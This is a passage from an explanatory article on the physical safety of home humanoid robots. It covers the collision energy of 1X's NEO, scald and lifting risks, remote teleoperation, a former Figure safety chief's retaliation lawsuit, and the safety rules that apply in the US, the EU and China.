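The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) uses the time interval that gives the highest value. An acceleration of 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 250, while American car crash tests allow up to 700 over that interval. A HIC below 250 would be reassuring only for the speed at which 1X measured it. With the same padding and contact, HIC rises with speed to the power of 2.5, so an arm that scored 250 at 2 metres per second would score about 8,000 at 8 metres per second. HIC also doesn't measure the risk of cuts or eye injuries.

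### One joule and 235 joules

A moving arm's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A falling robot releases energy equal to mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is how far its centre of mass drops. The table applies these formulas to NEO's listed weight and speeds, again using 2 kilograms for the arm's moving mass.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Arm moving at 1 m/s | 1 J |
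| Arm moving at 8 m/s | 64 J |
| Whole robot walking at 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
| Whole robot falling, with its centre of mass dropping 0.8 m | 235 J |
| Whole robot running at 6.2 m/s | 577 J |

The factory limits for brief impacts correspond to about 1.6 joules absorbed by the chest and 0.03 joules by the face. An arm moving at 1 metre per second is therefore within the chest limit, but the robot falling over releases about 150 times as much energy as that limit allows.

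The person would absorb only part of that energy, because the robot's limbs would fold, the floor would take some of the impact, and the robot would hit someone in a chair about halfway through its fall. The limits also mark the onset of pain, not injury. Even so, half the energy of the fall is about 70 times the limit for the chest, so a robot with gentle arms can still fall hard on someone. NEO sometimes falls over, according to Fortune (2026). Its low weight still helps a great deal, because a toppling Digit 5 would release roughly five times as much energy.

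The table also shows how much NEO's speed affects how hard it can hit. 1X presumably keeps the hands far below their listed speed of 8 metres per second near people, but if ordinary software sets that limit, a software fault could remove it. A Class I factory arm is physically limited to 0.25 metres per second, one thirty-second of the speed listed for NEO's hands.

### Kettles and remote operators

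A soft, slow arm can still spill a kettle. A litre of water at 95°C releases about 250,000 joules of heat as it cools to skin temperature, more than 1,000 times the energy of the robot's fall. Padding on the robot does not protect people from scalds or from a knife it is holding.

1X has therefore said that NEO will not handle hot, heavy or sharp objects. The restriction makes sense, but the robot's body does not enforce it. Unless a separate circuit does, the robot relies on a software safety policy or a person to recognise a hot pan. The restriction also excludes making tea, cooking and ironing, which are among the chores a person with weak hands most needs help with.

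For now, a human may be the one who recognises the hot pan. Fortune notes that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. For complicated chores, a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset operates the robot's body and looks through its cameras. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that human operators would control the robot at first and that the first American homes were due to receive it at the end of 2026. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described it in late October as a robot run by an operator in a headset.

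A remote operator can tell a kettle from a vase far more reliably than most models, but has a limited view and acts after a delay. If video and commands together take 0.3 seconds to transmit, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres before the operator's reaction has any effect. The operator also cannot stop the robot from falling when it trips, so low mass and padding matter just as much with a person in control. Remote operation also reduces privacy, since a stranger would be watching anyone who needs help in the bathroom.

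1X improved NEO's hands in 2026. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes tendon-driven fingers with touch sensing and force control, and adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. The hours logged by human operators will be poor evidence about the decisions of the learned policy that replaces them, though they will be good evidence about the body's strength and balance.

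No injury caused by a NEO in a customer's home appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of safety so far, because 1X does not appear to have published how many robots it has delivered or how long they have run.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, presents the views of Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI. Like Barez, Cass considers homes much harder for robots than factories. He also says humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures, though iMerit sells help with this. Cass argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. This is also true if it has to rely on padding, which is a reason to have both padding and better decisions.

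### Too light to hold someone up

A frail person may want a robot mainly for help with standing, walking or getting out of bed. These tasks need force, and the features that make NEO gentle also limit how much it can supply.

Steadying someone is the easier case. Take a person of 70 kilograms who starts to tip over like a rigid pole, with a centre of mass 0.95 metres above the floor, and a robot that holds them at a height of 1.4 metres. The force needed to stop them tipping further is:

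F = mg sin θ × 0.95 / 1.4

Here θ is the angle of the lean.

| Angle of the lean | Force needed |
|---|---|
| 5° | 41 N |
| 10° | 81 N |
| 20° | 159 N |

The robot must also avoid being pulled over, since it may fall on the person. If NEO spread its feet so that their edge was 30 centimetres from its centre of mass, it could resist about 63 newtons at that height, enough to hold a person leaning about 8 degrees. A 70-kilogram human carer in the same stance could resist 147 newtons. NEO could do somewhat better by leaning back or taking a step, as people do, but catching someone who is already falling takes more force than holding them still.

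1X lists a lifting capacity of 70 kilograms, a carrying capacity of 25 kilograms and an arm payload of 8 kilograms. Many adults weigh less than 70 kilograms, but the robot would also have to keep its balance while lifting them. If a 70-kilogram person's centre of mass were 30 centimetres in front of the point where the robot's weight rests on the floor, a 30-kilogram robot would have to put its own centre of mass 70 centimetres behind that point. With 25 kilograms of laundry at the same distance, the robot's centre of mass would need to be only 25 centimetres behind it.

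Lifting a 70-kilogram person also takes about 690 newtons, more than three times the highest clamping limit for factory arms. That force need not hurt if it is spread over the back and thighs, but the robot's controller would have to permit far more force during a lift than at any other time. If an error left the lifting limit in place while the robot washed someone's face, the robot could injure them badly. Backdrivable joints without brakes would also go slack in a power failure and drop the person.

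A light humanoid may therefore be more useful working with a ceiling hoist than replacing one. It could fetch the sling and help fit it, while the hoist carried the person's weight. A stronger robot could do more of the work alone, but it would need other ways to avoid hurting anyone.

### What Figure's former safety chief alleges

Figure AI, a Californian company, also wants to put humanoids in homes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that its robots completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56 per cent, in 30 homes where Figure had not trained them. These results come from Figure and measure completed chores rather than safety.

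Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed a complaint against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him for warning its executives about the robots. His main allegations concern the robot's strength and the company's response:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 model hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, and by his estimate with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.
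- A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missed an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door.
- The chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked its appearance.
- Figure stopped work on certifying the emergency stop.
- The company cut back a safety plan after showing it to investors.

Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports most of these claims, and Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds the one about the emergency stop. A Figure spokesperson replied that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. Gruendel says Figure gave him a pay rise and a favourable review only weeks before dismissing him on 2 September 2025, and that it told him then the reason was a change in business direction.

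Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that no claim in the case had gone to trial as of 6 December 2026. So no court has found that the robots can fracture a skull or that Figure cut back its safety plans.

A verdict might not settle how hard the robot can hit, either. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, says Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination. California law protects an employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation, so he could win even if his measurements turned out to be too high. He could also lose despite accurate measurements if Figure had an unrelated reason to dismiss him. One of the laws he relies on presumes retaliation when a dismissal follows within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer rebuts that presumption.

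The claim about force is physically plausible. If the pain threshold it refers to is close to the 130-newton factory limit for the forehead, twenty times that is about 2,600 newtons. In the simple collision model, an unpadded arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms would reach that force at 4.6 metres per second, well below the top speed that 1X lists for NEO's hands. The calculation shows that a humanoid could hit this hard, but not that Figure 02 did, and the model is crude at such high forces.

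Gruendel himself had made public promises about safety on Figure's behalf. heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* describes his announcement of a centre that would test how well the robots recognise people and animals and move to avoid injuring them. Figure planned to publish quarterly reports. In June 2025, Gruendel also praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery. Figure's lawyers may quote that post, although battery safety is not evidence of how hard the robot can hit.

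The allegations concern Figure 02, but the company's current robot is Figure 03. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says consumer sales will begin only once the company has proved the robots are safe and reliable. Buyers would learn more about Figure 03's safety from independent impact tests, reported with speeds and contact points, than from the lawsuit.

### Which rules apply at home

Few of the rules for robots near people fit a humanoid in someone's living room.

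| Rule | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Excludes household products |
| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Industrial robots that have to balance | Does not extend to homes |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| US workplace safety law | Employees | Does not protect the people who live in the home |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Machines, including those for consumers | Requires an independent assessment only for some of them |
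| China's proposed ethics standard | Humanoids that work closely with people | Leaves mechanical safety to another standard |

The United States has no federal safety tests specifically for humanoid robots, according to Failure-First, a blog on AI failures. An employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace could protect a paid carer who works beside a robot, but not the person receiving care. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous household products, usually after they have reached the market. It worked on table saws for two decades and ended that work without issuing a rule, which suggests that a mandatory limit on how hard a household robot may hit would not come quickly.

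The European regulation will apply to home humanoids as machines, and their makers will have to assess the danger from collisions and falls. The regulation also requires an independent assessment of self-evolving safety systems. A maker that relied on low weight and padding might avoid this assessment, because neither involves machine learning. If the robot also relied on a trained network to keep its hands slow near people, it could need the independent assessment.

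Sárosi's review of humanoid research found that most studies deal with physical safety and fewer with standards. Engineers likewise know a good deal about soft bodies and collision forces, but no authority has yet used that knowledge to set a widely accepted limit on how hard a home robot can hit.

China has moved furthest towards rules written for humanoids. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that work closely with people, including in home care, elderly care and childcare. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that users would have to agree before any intimate physical contact. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots and have a one-touch control for their emotional mode. Each would also carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace who was responsible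 for an incident.

Requiring consent addresses a problem that force limits cannot, since a robot can wash someone gently against their will. Force limits are still needed, because a person who agrees to be washed can be hurt if the robot is rough or falls on them. The consent requirement is hard to apply to someone with advanced dementia, who may need intimate care every day but be unable to confirm that they agree. If the final text lets a relative agree on their behalf, the robot will still need a way to respond when the person pulls away.

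The proposal, as Stan describes it, does not limit how hard or fast a robot may touch someone. Such a limit would fit better in the mechanical safety rules, which are among the eight other mandatory standards the ministry plans for humanoids. The public can comment on the ethics proposal from 3 to 9 December, and three Chinese humanoid makers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft it.
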